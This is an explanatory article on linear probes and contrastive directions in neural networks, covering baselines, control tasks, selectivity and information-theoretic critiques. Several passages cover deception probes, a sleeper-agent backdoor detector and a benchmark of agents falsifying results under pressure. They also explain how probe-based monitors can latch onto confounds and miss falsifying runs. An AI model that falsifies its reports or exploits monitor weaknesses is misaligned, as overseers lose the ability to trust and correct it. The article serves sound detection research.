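# What linear probes and contrastive directions recover from a neural network: the intended variable, an unused one, or a confound

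## What is a probe, and what can its success mean?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to find out whether that activity carries a particular piece of information, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true. Each layer of the network transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next layer, until the last layer produces the output. The list that a layer computes for one word or text is called an activation. An activation may hold thousands of numbers whose meanings no engineer chose, and probing is one of the main ways to find out what they represent.

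Belinkov's critical survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors. Studies of neural translation systems followed a year later. Older translation programs handled grammar explicitly and the neural ones did not, so researchers wanted to know how much grammar the neural ones had learned. Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for image recognition in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016).

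In Belinkov's notation, the network is a function f that maps an input x to an output, its activation at layer l is fₗ(x), and the probe is a second function g that maps fₗ(x) to some property z. The network first learns its own task, such as predicting missing words. Researchers then freeze its weights and train g on its activations. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, which measure it without changing it. Unlike a thermometer, though, a probe does not come calibrated and has to learn its scale from examples that the analyst has labelled.

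### From a sentence to an accuracy figure

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) show the sentence "Soon she was running the office" with its part-of-speech tags: adverb, pronoun, past-tense verb, "-ing" verb form, determiner, singular noun. The sentence comes from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text annotated with 45 such tags. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) ran 39,832 training sentences from this collection through ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector based on the surrounding words, and trained probes on its first-layer activations.

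For the word "running", then, the probe receives one activation h. A linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b). The table A has one row of weights for each of the 45 tags. The probe multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in a row, adds up the products and adds that tag's constant from b. This gives 45 scores, s₁ to s₄₅. The softmax turns them into probabilities:

P(tag k) = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₄₅))

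Training adjusts A and b to give the correct tag a high probability, by lowering the average of −log P(correct tag) over all the training words. Alain and Bengio point out that this is a convex problem for a linear probe, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. The analyst then tests the probe on sentences held back from training, because a probe with many weights can memorise the sentences it was fitted on. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe correctly tagged 97.2% of the words in held-out sentences.

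How impressive 97.2% is depends on the baseline. The majority baseline is the score for always answering with the most common label, and *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) puts it at 13.2% for another English corpus with 45 tags. A stronger baseline uses the fact that most words nearly always carry the same tag. Zhang and Bowman gave every word in the Penn Treebank the tag it most often had in the training sentences, without using a neural network, and were right 89.9% of the time. Their probes reached about 93.7% on an untrained network with random weights and about 97% on their best trained network. These probes had an extra layer and so were not linear, which makes the figures only roughly comparable with Hewitt and Liang's. Still, most of the gap between 13% and 97% has little to do with what the network learned. A property is decodable when a probe predicts it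 better than a stated baseline, so what decodability shows depends heavily on the baseline chosen.

### Directions, with and without labels

Each row of A has as many entries as the activation h, so we can picture it as an arrow in the space of possible activations. The weighted sum is the projection of h onto that arrow, multiplied by the arrow's length, and it measures how far h lies in the arrow's direction. A single direction is enough for a yes-or-no property.

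Researchers can also build a probe by simpler methods than training a classifier. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of deception detectors, describes a "mass-mean" probe, whose direction w is the average activation for deceptive texts minus the average for honest texts. A new activation h gets the score w·h and is classified as deceptive if the score is above a threshold. To evaluate the scores without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

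Both the classifier and the difference of averages are supervised, since the analyst has to label which training texts are deceptive. Unsupervised contrastive methods don't need such labels. The analyst writes contrast pairs, each made of two copies of a question, one with "Yes" appended and the other with "No", and does not say which answer is correct. The method then searches for a direction that separates the two members of each pair in some regular way. Contrast-consistent search, the best-known example, looks for a direction that gives them confident and opposite scores. These methods are useful for studying what a network represents as true on questions where no human has reliable labels. However, nothing in the procedure specifies that the direction should represent truth, so the analyst has to add that interpretation afterwards.

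A method that uses contrastive pairs can still be supervised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes a 2024 detector for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The detector's direction came from prompts in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and the analysts knew which answer was which. It detected triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. Its developers attributed this to triggered and ordinary inputs lying so far apart in activation space that many directions would have separated them.

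### Why people rely on probes

The main practical reason to use probes is that they need little extra computation. A company that runs a language model computes the activations anyway, and a probe only has to take a weighted sum of them. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes that flag conversations where significant harm might follow. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models given the same task, with roughly a million times less computation. They did less well when false alarms had to be rare. With false alarms held to 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

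The same method works at any layer of almost any network. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018), linear part-of-speech probes on a four-layer ELMo scored 97.36% at the first layer and 96.58% at the fourth. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) applied linear probes for word identity and inflection to Qwen2.5, a much newer family of language models.

A linear probe's accuracy reflects how accessible a property is to a weighted sum of a layer's activations, not just whether the layer contains the information. Alain and Bengio start from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that no layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it. When they probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the category of the picture, the error was 99% at the input and fell almost steadily to 31% at the last block of layers. The information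 was already in the pixels, but the later layers made it easier for a linear probe to use. This can happen even without training. On handwritten digits, the layers of an untrained network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

Much of the current interest in probes is in detecting falsehood and deception, where a monitor that reads activations might catch what the output conceals. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for linear probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents working under pressure, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. As with high-stakes conversations, the practical figure is lower, and the probe caught only 18.9% of the falsifying runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

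### Four explanations of a high score

Belinkov found that researchers had drawn several different conclusions from a good probe score, often without defining their terms: that the representation was of high quality, that the information was readable or extractable, or that the score showed how the network did its own task. If a part-of-speech probe is right 97% of the time, there are at least four possible explanations, and researchers can tell them apart only by changing the data or the network.

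The network may compute the part of speech and use it. For example, after identifying "running" as a verb in this sentence, it could predict that an object will follow. If so, the probe should keep working on new and unusual sentences, and changing the activation to encode a noun should shift the network's predictions towards words that suit a noun. A linear probe's success does not by itself show that later layers use the part of speech. Some early researchers thought it pointed to this explanation because a more complex probe might compute features itself, but keeping the probe simple limits only what the probe can do.

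The network may also hold the variable without using it. Barez and colleagues mention information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. The probe would again generalise well, but erasing the information would not change the output. Elazar and colleagues looked for such cases with amnesic probing, which removes what a probe can read and measures how the network's behaviour changes. A probe could identify phrase beginnings in BERT, a 2018 language model, with 85% accuracy against a majority baseline of 59%, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. Elazar and colleagues suspect that an earlier layer had already used it. Barez and colleagues caution that the output may also stay the same because the network has a second copy of the information elsewhere.

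A third possibility is that the probe learned the tags itself instead of reading them from the network. Activations usually reveal which word the network is reading, and with enough labelled examples a probe can learn a tag for each word. If so, the probe should score well on an untrained network, score poorly on words absent from the training sentences, and get much worse when labelled examples are scarce. When Zhang and Bowman cut the probe's training data to 1%, accuracy on the untrained network did fall steeply, from about 94% to under 75%, which is worse than a simple word-to-tag list built from the same data (81.8%). Accuracy on the best trained network fell by only about two points, so its activations must have given the probe information beyond word identity. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which give each word type a random label, directly test how much a probe can memorise.

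Finally, the probe may read a confound, another variable that correlates with the target in the analyst's data. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Researchers can test for a confound without changing the network by scoring the probe on new data in which the two variables disagree. If the probe reads the confound, its score should collapse, or fall below chance if the correlation is reversed. More data like the original will not reveal the problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* examines a set-up in which researchers fit a probe on contexts where the model is expected to answer truthfully, then apply it to contexts where the model is expected to deceive. In every fitting example, the true answer is also the answer the task prescribes, so those examples cannot show which of the two the probe has learned.

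There is no sharp line between a probe that computes the label itself and one that reads a confound, because word identity also correlates with part of speech. They are best distinguished by where the mapping to the label comes from. In the dictionary case, the probe learns its own rule from word identity, and the rule is mostly right because words have typical tags. With a confound, the probe may have found a single variable that the network represents well but the analyst has misnamed. More than one explanation can hold at once. In the example, a word list could account for about 90 of the 97 points, and the rest could still reflect grammar that the network computes and uses.

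How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for showing that information is present, comparing layers, triage and suggesting hypotheses. They reject claims about what a model uses, and assessments of its safety, that rest on probing alone. For detection, they require only that the information be present, as in the sleeper-agent case. That seems right about use, since a detector can work on a variable that the network ignores. But confounds still matter, because a detector that responds to the wrong variable will fail when circumstances change, and monitors are meant to work in changed circumstances.

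### The analyst chooses the question

Every probe depends on a property that someone chose and labels that someone assigned. Belinkov considers this a built-in limit of the method because it ties research to existing annotated data, often in English, and to properties that people already expected to matter. A probe with 45 outputs will assign one of 45 tags to every word, even if the network groups words quite differently. Low accuracy doesn't show that the property is absent either, since it may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

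A probe's name can also cover more than its labels do. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes, all of them linear, and observes that supposed deception probes are often trained as lie detectors. McKenzie and colleagues took their labels from another language model, GPT-4o, and dropped the cases it rated ambiguous. They also found that the first examples it wrote relied too heavily on particular words, and they filtered out texts whose labels could be guessed from words such as "minor" or "trivial". Their scores therefore measure agreement with GPT-4o on fairly clear cases, though their spot checks supported its labels. In *AgentDecept*, the agents ran on Google's Gemini, while the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The AUROC of 0.979 therefore shows that falsification can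 be detected from a second model's activations as it processes the record, but it doesn't show what happened inside Gemini.

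## Does the representation hold the property, or did the probe learn it?

To find out how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorised tags, Hewitt and Liang also trained the probe on a control task. This task has the same inputs and set of labels as the real one, but each word's label is chosen at random. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them well only by memorising them, and high accuracy shows that the probe can learn a great deal by itself.

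### How to build a control task

For their part-of-speech control task, Hewitt and Liang drew one of the 45 tags at random for each distinct word in the Penn Treebank. Common tags were more likely to be drawn, so that each tag would be about as frequent as in the real data. They then replaced the real tag of every occurrence of a word with the one drawn for that word, trained a new probe of the same design on the same activations, and measured its accuracy on held-out sentences. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

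Suppose the training text consists of two sentences, "the dogs run" and "the run ended", and there are only three tags. The draw gives "the" the label verb, "dogs" determiner, "run" determiner and "ended" noun. In the real data "run" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, but its control label is determiner in both. The test sentence is "the dogs ended the run":

| | the | dogs | ended | the | run |
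|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | noun |
| Control label | verb | determiner | noun | verb | determiner |

A probe that memorises the control label of every word gets all five control labels right. If it also gets all five real tags right, its selectivity is 100 − 100 = 0, and its success on the real task is weak evidence about the network. A second probe also gets all five real tags right but has memorised only the control label of "the". It gets two of the five control labels right, so its selectivity is 100 − 40 = 60 points. This probe is less likely to have learned the real tags word by word, because it did poorly on the control task, where memorising words is the only way to do well.

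On real text, even a probe that has memorised the label of every training word will score below 100% on the control task, because some test words never occurred in training and it can only guess their labels.

### How much the probes memorised

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with probes that have a hidden layer. A hidden layer computes a number of intermediate weighted sums, called units, and sets the negative ones to zero before passing them on. This allows the probe to combine features in ways that a single weighted sum cannot. Their results on the first layer of ELMo were as follows (all in per cent, with selectivity in points):

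| Probe | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The hidden layer raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one. Cutting it from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered tagging accuracy and removed much of the memorising, so most of those units contributed little to tagging. Even the linear probe learned the random labels well enough to get seven in ten tokens right. Restricting it to rank 10, which forces its 45 rows of weights to be mixtures of only ten directions, reduced the memorising.

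Dropout, which switches off a random part of the probe's input or units at each training step, was then the most popular way to keep probes simple. It raised the selectivity of the linear probe but slightly lowered that of the probes with hidden layers, where an increase was needed. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights both worked better for part of speech, though only at some settings.

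Grammatical links between words were a harder test. In a dependency tree, every word except the root attaches to another word, its head, and the probe must find that head's position in the sentence. For the control, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. The bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on real links and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. The selectivity of 16.7 in their discussion is for a version with dropout. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on real links and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. Selectivity can be negative because a word's random rule depends only on its type, while its real head depends on the sentence.

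The control task measures how well this kind of probe could have learned the task from word identity alone, so these figures don't prove that the hidden-layer probes memorised the real links. Hewitt and Liang allow that some information about syntactic trees may be present in a form that a bilinear probe cannot extract, in which case the more accurate probe is worth using despite its low selectivity.

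### Comparing layers, and comparing with an untrained network

Zhang and Bowman used an older safeguard, the random-representation baseline. It trains the probe on an untrained network with the real labels, whereas a control task randomises only the labels. Hewitt and Liang used both to revisit the standard finding that part of speech is easier to predict from ELMo's first layer than from its second.

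Their linear probe was more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the probe could identify words more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and predict each word's typical tag. If so, the small advantage in accuracy is weak evidence that the first layer represents part of speech better.

The untrained network mixed ELMo's context-free word vectors with random weights, and the linear probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly from the result. A probe with a hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the untrained network (97.1%) than on ELMo's second layer (97.0%). Judged by accuracy alone, ELMo's training seems to have added nothing by its second layer. However, the hidden-layer probe's selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on the second layer, so it had less access to word identity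 on the trained layer and still did about as well. Hewitt and Liang infer that it must have relied on something ELMo had learned. The pattern held only partly for dependency links. The hidden-layer probe was again more selective on the second layer, but the bilinear probe was slightly less selective there (6.2 against 6.7).

### Neighbouring words

Selectivity measures only how well a probe can memorise labels for word types. It does not show whether the network uses the property, which interventions such as amnesic probing can test, or whether the network's task required the property. It also does not control for any confound other than word identity.

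The rest of the sentence is one such confound. A common argument for probing one activation at a time was that a simple probe, seeing only one word's vector, cannot work out grammar from the surrounding words. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, tested how well probes could identify the neighbouring words from that one vector. The probes had a single hidden layer of 64 units and chose among 8,282 word types. From layer 3 of BERT, they named the next word correctly 62.3% of the time. The best accuracy was 51.2% for the previous word and 14.7% for words three steps away. From BERT's input layer, which has not yet mixed in any context, accuracy was between 6% and 12%.

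A probe could learn to tag "run" as a noun whenever "the" comes before it, even if the network has not computed anything like a part of speech. A control task would not detect this. Control labels depend only on the word itself, so neighbouring words don't help predict them, and a probe that relied on neighbours for the real task could still be highly selective. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should rule it out.

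They think no existing baseline does. An untrained network also mixes information about neighbouring words into each word's representation, but a trained one may simply preserve that information better. Their results also suggest another reading of the well-known pattern in which part of speech is easiest to predict from early layers and sentence structure from middle ones. A word's immediate neighbours are easiest to recover from BERT's early layers, and words two or three positions away are easiest to recover from its middle layers.

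Weakening the probe by limiting its training data didn't settle the matter either. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to predict the type of a dependency link, and those on BERT's input layer beat those on layer 6 up to 1,024 training examples. Layer 6 won only after that. If it held ready-made grammatical relations, we might expect its advantage to be greatest when examples are few. They suspect that the probe first learns easy cues such as "the", which are clearest in the input layer, where context has not blurred them. The number of dimensions also mattered. When they joined ELMo's input vector to a copy of itself, which adds no information, probes on it learned faster and overtook those on ELMo's first layer in the small-data range.

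Zhang and Bowman got a different result. When they cut the training data to 1%, the trained network did far better than an untrained one. The two results are compatible because 1% of the Treebank is still several thousand words and the baselines were different. Kunz and Kuhlmann also showed only that the neighbours are available to probes, not that probes rely on them.

### The objection from information theory

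A more basic objection is that there was never a choice to make between reading the property and learning the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the tag T and the activation R:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activation, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty after seeing it, both in bits. Nobody can compute H(T|R) directly, but a probe's average loss on test data estimates it. Apart from sampling error, this estimate is too high by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true tag probabilities and the probe's. A better probe reduces this excess. On this view, analysts should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large, and restricting it for the sake of selectivity only makes the estimate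 worse.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. It gives each word type a single label, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a language task, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Selectivity penalises probes that memorise well, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang had noted that their less selective probe often made mistakes such as labelling "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name because of its final "s". They thought the probe might be combining cues that the network kept separate. Pimentel and colleagues reply that this probe made fewer mistakes overall, and so would mislead an analyst less often.

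Pimentel and colleagues then extend the argument to probing as a whole. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle one could reconstruct a sentence from its activations. BERT's activations therefore hold exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does, and so do those of an untrained network that keeps different sentences apart. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would tell us about the language and nothing about the network.

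Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements show why this account is incomplete. Instead of random labels, they used a control function, which keeps the real tags but replaces each activation with a context-free vector for the word. They then compared how much uncertainty about the tags remained with each representation in eleven languages. For English, the uncertainty fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText, a set of ready-made word vectors, and to 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits from context. The gain was −0.13 bits for Turkish and was positive in only five of the eleven languages. The true gain can't be negative, because BERT's activation already identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to the difficulty of learning from limited data. If so, the estimates depend on how easy the information is to extract, which their definition leaves out. They acknowledge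 this and suggest that future work should define ease of extraction rigorously.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original distinction with the same mathematics. Rearranging the terms gives

probe's loss = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

H(T) is the same for every network and every probe, so a low loss can come from informative activations, which raise I(T;R), or from a probe that fits well, which lowers the KL term. These are Hewitt and Liang's two explanations. The distinction would disappear if the probe were perfect, because the KL term would be zero, but no actual probe is perfect.

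Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control tasks and control functions have nearly the same errors, and that the two methods agree closely in practice. They derive the first claim, which holds if randomisation is ideal. The evidence for the second is weak. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two methods' scores was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same score correlate about as weakly, which is an odd standard.

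### Measuring effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure of ease of extraction based on data compression. In their setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the activations have a simple relation to the labels, a probe can learn it from a few examples, and Alice can use the probe to compress the remaining labels.

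In the "online" version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. For the first block, of t₁ labels, neither side has a trained probe, so each label costs log₂K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the second block. They retrain on everything sent so far before each further block. With blocks ending at t₁, t₂, … up to t_S, the total is:

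L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations), for i = 1 to S−1

Here pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels gives to the next block. A label that the probe gave a probability of 50% takes one bit to encode, and one it gave 99% takes about 0.014 bits. Voita and Titov end the blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, up to 100% of the data. For the Penn Treebank's 950,028 training labels, the first block has about 950 labels at 5.5 bits each, or about 5,200 bits. The number of bits for the later blocks depends on how fast the probe learns.

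They used Hewitt and Liang's two-hidden-layer probe with 1,000 units per layer, one of the least selective designs. On ELMo's first layer, it scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random labels, a gap of under six points. The description length was 96,000 bits for the real tags and 515,000 bits for the random labels, more than five times as long. On ELMo's context-free input layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real tags (93.7%), since a lookup table is enough to predict the random labels. The description length was still shorter for the real tags, at 173,000 bits against 302,000.

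A second version explicitly sends the probe's weights and counts the bits they require, and it gave similar results. Voita and Titov conclude that using less training data, as Zhang and Bowman did, and using smaller probes, as Hewitt and Liang did, both indirectly measure the strength of the same regularity. They also report that description length, unlike accuracy, stayed stable across ten probe designs, so analysts don't need to search for a selective probe. Description length is a better measure than the difference between two accuracies near the ceiling. It does not answer Kunz and Kuhlmann's objection, because a short code shows that the labels were easy to predict but not what information the probe used to predict them.

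In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) doubt that a probe should be judged by a single number. The number of bits needed to send the weights depends on prior assumptions about which weights are likely, and an analyst could choose these assumptions to favour a particular probe. Pimentel and colleagues prefer to plot accuracy against complexity and keep only the probes that no other probe beats on both, which together form the Pareto frontier. One of their complexity measures is how well a probe can fit its training set with shuffled labels. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, they shuffle token by token, so the same word can have different labels in different places.

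They argue against looking at simplicity alone because it favours "one-hot" vectors, which have no linguistic content. Each is a row of zeros with a single 1 to mark which word it is. With the simplest probes, one-hot vectors did better than every other representation tested, including BERT, because word identity is the most useful clue and they supply it directly. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, context-free vectors beat BERT at part-of-speech labelling at every level of probe complexity, measured by the size of the probe's weights.

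*Pareto Probing* attributes the problem to the task. A dictionary lookup already labels 86% of English words correctly in its data, which leaves little for context to add. When the probes had to reconstruct a sentence's whole dependency tree instead, BERT scored 0.57 in English for the area under its frontier, against 0.40 for fastText. BERT was also ahead in three of the other four languages, all except Marathi, which has a very small training set. So part of the dispute over how to choose a probe came from testing on a property that a dictionary lookup can mostly predict.

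### When the two baselines disagree

Control tasks and untrained networks are supposed to measure the same thing, the probe's capacity to learn the task on its own. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where they gave opposite answers. In place of a separate classifier, they put a sequence of trainable vectors in front of the input to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and kept the model's own weights fixed. GPT-2 then produced the label itself as its next token. They compared this with two ordinary probes on part of speech (accuracies in per cent):

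| Probe | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Control labels, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| With hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 |

Prompting is the worst of the three probes by selectivity but easily the best by the untrained-network test, because its accuracy on an untrained network barely beats the 12.6% that comes from always giving the most common tag. Li and colleagues prefer the untrained-network test. They question the assumption that control accuracy depends on the probe alone, and show that it fell for every probe when they replaced trained GPT-2 with an untrained version, from 69.6% to 45.7% for the probe with hidden layers.

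That criticism of control tasks seems correct, and Hewitt and Liang's own layer comparison depends on the same fact, that some activations make words easier to identify than others. But the untrained network is not a neutral baseline either, because prompting works through the network's own computations, and random weights may disrupt those far more than they disrupt a classifier attached from outside. Li and colleagues raise a similar possibility and leave it open. With a trained GPT-2, the prompt learned arbitrary labels for nearly three-quarters of the words, so it has some capacity to learn a task.

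A probe's accuracy on an "untrained" network means little unless we know which parts of the network were random. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network kept ELMo's trained word vectors, and random labels were easier to learn from it than from ELMo itself. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, and random labels became harder to learn.

### A control for position

A part-of-speech probe can most obviously memorise word types, but other probes can take other shortcuts, and the control has to match the shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the method to language models that reason in writing. Mehrafarin and Konstas gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each question twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once for the answer alone. They then copied an activation from one token of the written reasoning into the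 end of the answer-only prompt. If the model then answered correctly, they labelled the activation "recovering", and otherwise "failed". Linear probes predicted this label from the activation with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen over 25 tasks.

Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe might score well just by detecting a token's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this with two controls. In the first, every activation at a given position gets the same random label, so the probe can learn the labels only by detecting position. In the second, they shuffled the real labels among the activations at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between activations and labels. The control probes had average AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.55 for Llama, and 0.60 and 0.53 for Qwen.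 Mehrafarin and Konstas call the difference between the real probe's AUROC and a control's "selectivity", but because it is a difference between AUROCs, it isn't comparable with Hewitt and Liang's figures.

Position therefore explains only a small part of the average result. In one of the 50 cases, Qwen on questions about causal judgement, the real probe scored 0.52 and did no better than the first control, which the average alone would not show. A probe could still beat the second control by learning only to recognise easy questions, which may yield recovering activations all along their chains of reasoning. That control shuffles labels between questions, which removes this pattern from the control data but leaves it in the real data. Shuffling labels within each question's chain would test for this shortcut, because every question would keep its success rate.

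## Can a network carry information that its task does not need?

Even if a probe passes every control for memorisation and does read a property from the activations, the network may not need that property for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks on data in which the property could not help, then probing for it.

### Training on a single tense

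Their networks learned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and a classifier compares the two vectors. Ravichander and colleagues took the full MultiNLI training set, which has 392,702 sentence pairs, and kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. The tense of the main verb can't help a network sort these pairs, because it is the same in all of them. They built two more sets the same way, one of 102,452 pairs with only singular subjects and one of 43,178 pairs with only singular direct objects. They call these control datasets. A control dataset changes what the network learns from, whereas Hewitt and Liang's control tasks change the labels the probe has to predict.

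Having less training data might itself change how a network represents tense, so Ravichander and colleagues also trained networks on unrestricted samples of MultiNLI of the same size. They then froze all the encoders and trained probes on ordinary sentences, half in the past tense and half in the present, so chance accuracy was 50%. Each probe was nonlinear, with one hidden layer of 200 units. A high score therefore means that a small nonlinear network could extract the tense, but the tense need not lie along a single direction.

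The simplest encoder, CBOW, adds up the vectors of the words and ignores their order. The others are BiLSTMs, which read the sentence in both directions and compute a vector at each word. They then average these vectors, take the largest value in each dimension, or keep the last vector. The probes scored as follows (in per cent):

| Encoder | Tense, sample | Tense, control | Subject, sample | Subject, control | Object, sample | Object, control |
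|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 82.36 | 82.20 | 76.55 | 75.69 | 75.49 | 74.38 |
| BiLSTM, average | 82.93 | 82.79 | 79.53 | 78.81 | 76.11 | 75.48 |
| BiLSTM, largest | 81.14 | 81.04 | 78.56 | 79.51 | 74.79 | 72.44 |
| BiLSTM, last | 80.43 | 78.44 | 81.52 | 78.90 | 72.65 | 72.82 |

For tense, the averaged BiLSTM scored 82.79% after training on past-tense pairs only and 82.93% after training on the unrestricted sample. Across all twelve comparisons, restricting the training data lowered the score by 0.8 points on average and 2.6 at most, and raised it in two cases. The restricted networks had also learned their task. On past-tense inference pairs, the averaged BiLSTM was right 65.1% of the time after restricted training and 63.5% after unrestricted training.

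So the probe's score hardly depended on whether the property could have been useful. The networks with unrestricted training may still have used tense, since the probe would have scored about the same either way. The filter was also imperfect. When Ravichander and colleagues applied their automatic tense rule to the probing data, it matched the existing labels only 89.4% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got through. The rule also checked only main verbs, so the tense of other verbs could still vary.

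### What splitting the words rules out

The probe could not have scored well by memorising the tense of each main verb. Ravichander and colleagues took their probing tasks from *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018), which deliberately used different main verbs in the training and test sentences. A probe that had only memorised that "walked" is past and "sings" is present would have no stored answer for "lied". To get the tense right, it has to use something that the activation for "lied" shares with those for other past-tense verbs, or a clue from the rest of the sentence.

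The other words in a sentence often indicate the answer. Conneau and colleagues found that in 95.2% of the test sentences for tense, the main verb's tense was also the most common one in the sentence. A simple classifier with no neural network, based only on which words occurred, was right 77.7% of the time on tense, 68.9% on subject number and 64.0% on object number. Its best clues for the past were other past-tense verbs, such as "sensed" and "announced". The split stops a probe from memorising the target word, but the probe can still memorise the words around it. This makes 82.79% less impressive than its distance from 50% suggests, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of training, because both were tested on the same probing sentences.

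### Where the tense came from

All these encoders started from GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from which words occur near each other in a large collection of text. Ravichander and colleagues trained the encoders again on all of MultiNLI, once starting from GloVe and once from random word vectors. Starting from random vectors instead of GloVe lowered the tense probe's accuracy from 83.74% to 60.14% with CBOW and from 82.48% to 61.40% with the averaged BiLSTM. Accuracy for subject and object number also fell, by about ten points each with CBOW.

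Most of the tense information must therefore have come from GloVe and not from learning inference. Past-tense verbs occur in similar contexts, so their GloVe vectors share features that let a probe recognise the tense of verbs that were not in its training data. Researchers who probe such a network to find what it learned from inference are therefore probing the results of both training tasks. GloVe's exact share is uncertain because the networks with random word vectors were also worse at inference (57.0% against 62.2% for CBOW).

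Conneau and colleagues had already found that a probe could identify tense even if the network had not been trained on natural language inference. With a BiLSTM that had random weights and read a different set of pretrained word vectors, the probe was 89.2% accurate. After the BiLSTM was trained on inference, accuracy was 86.7%. A plain average of the word vectors gave 89.1%. *No Training Required*, a study of random sentence encoders, also reported surprisingly good results from combining pretrained word vectors with untrained weights.

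*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. It compares a trained model with 100 copies that keep its word vectors but have random weights in every later layer, and counts only the trained model's advantage over these copies. A trained model can pass this test. For information about space, the trained model's layers did only slightly better than the random copies, but by the last layers chance could not plausibly explain the difference (a Z-score of about 25).

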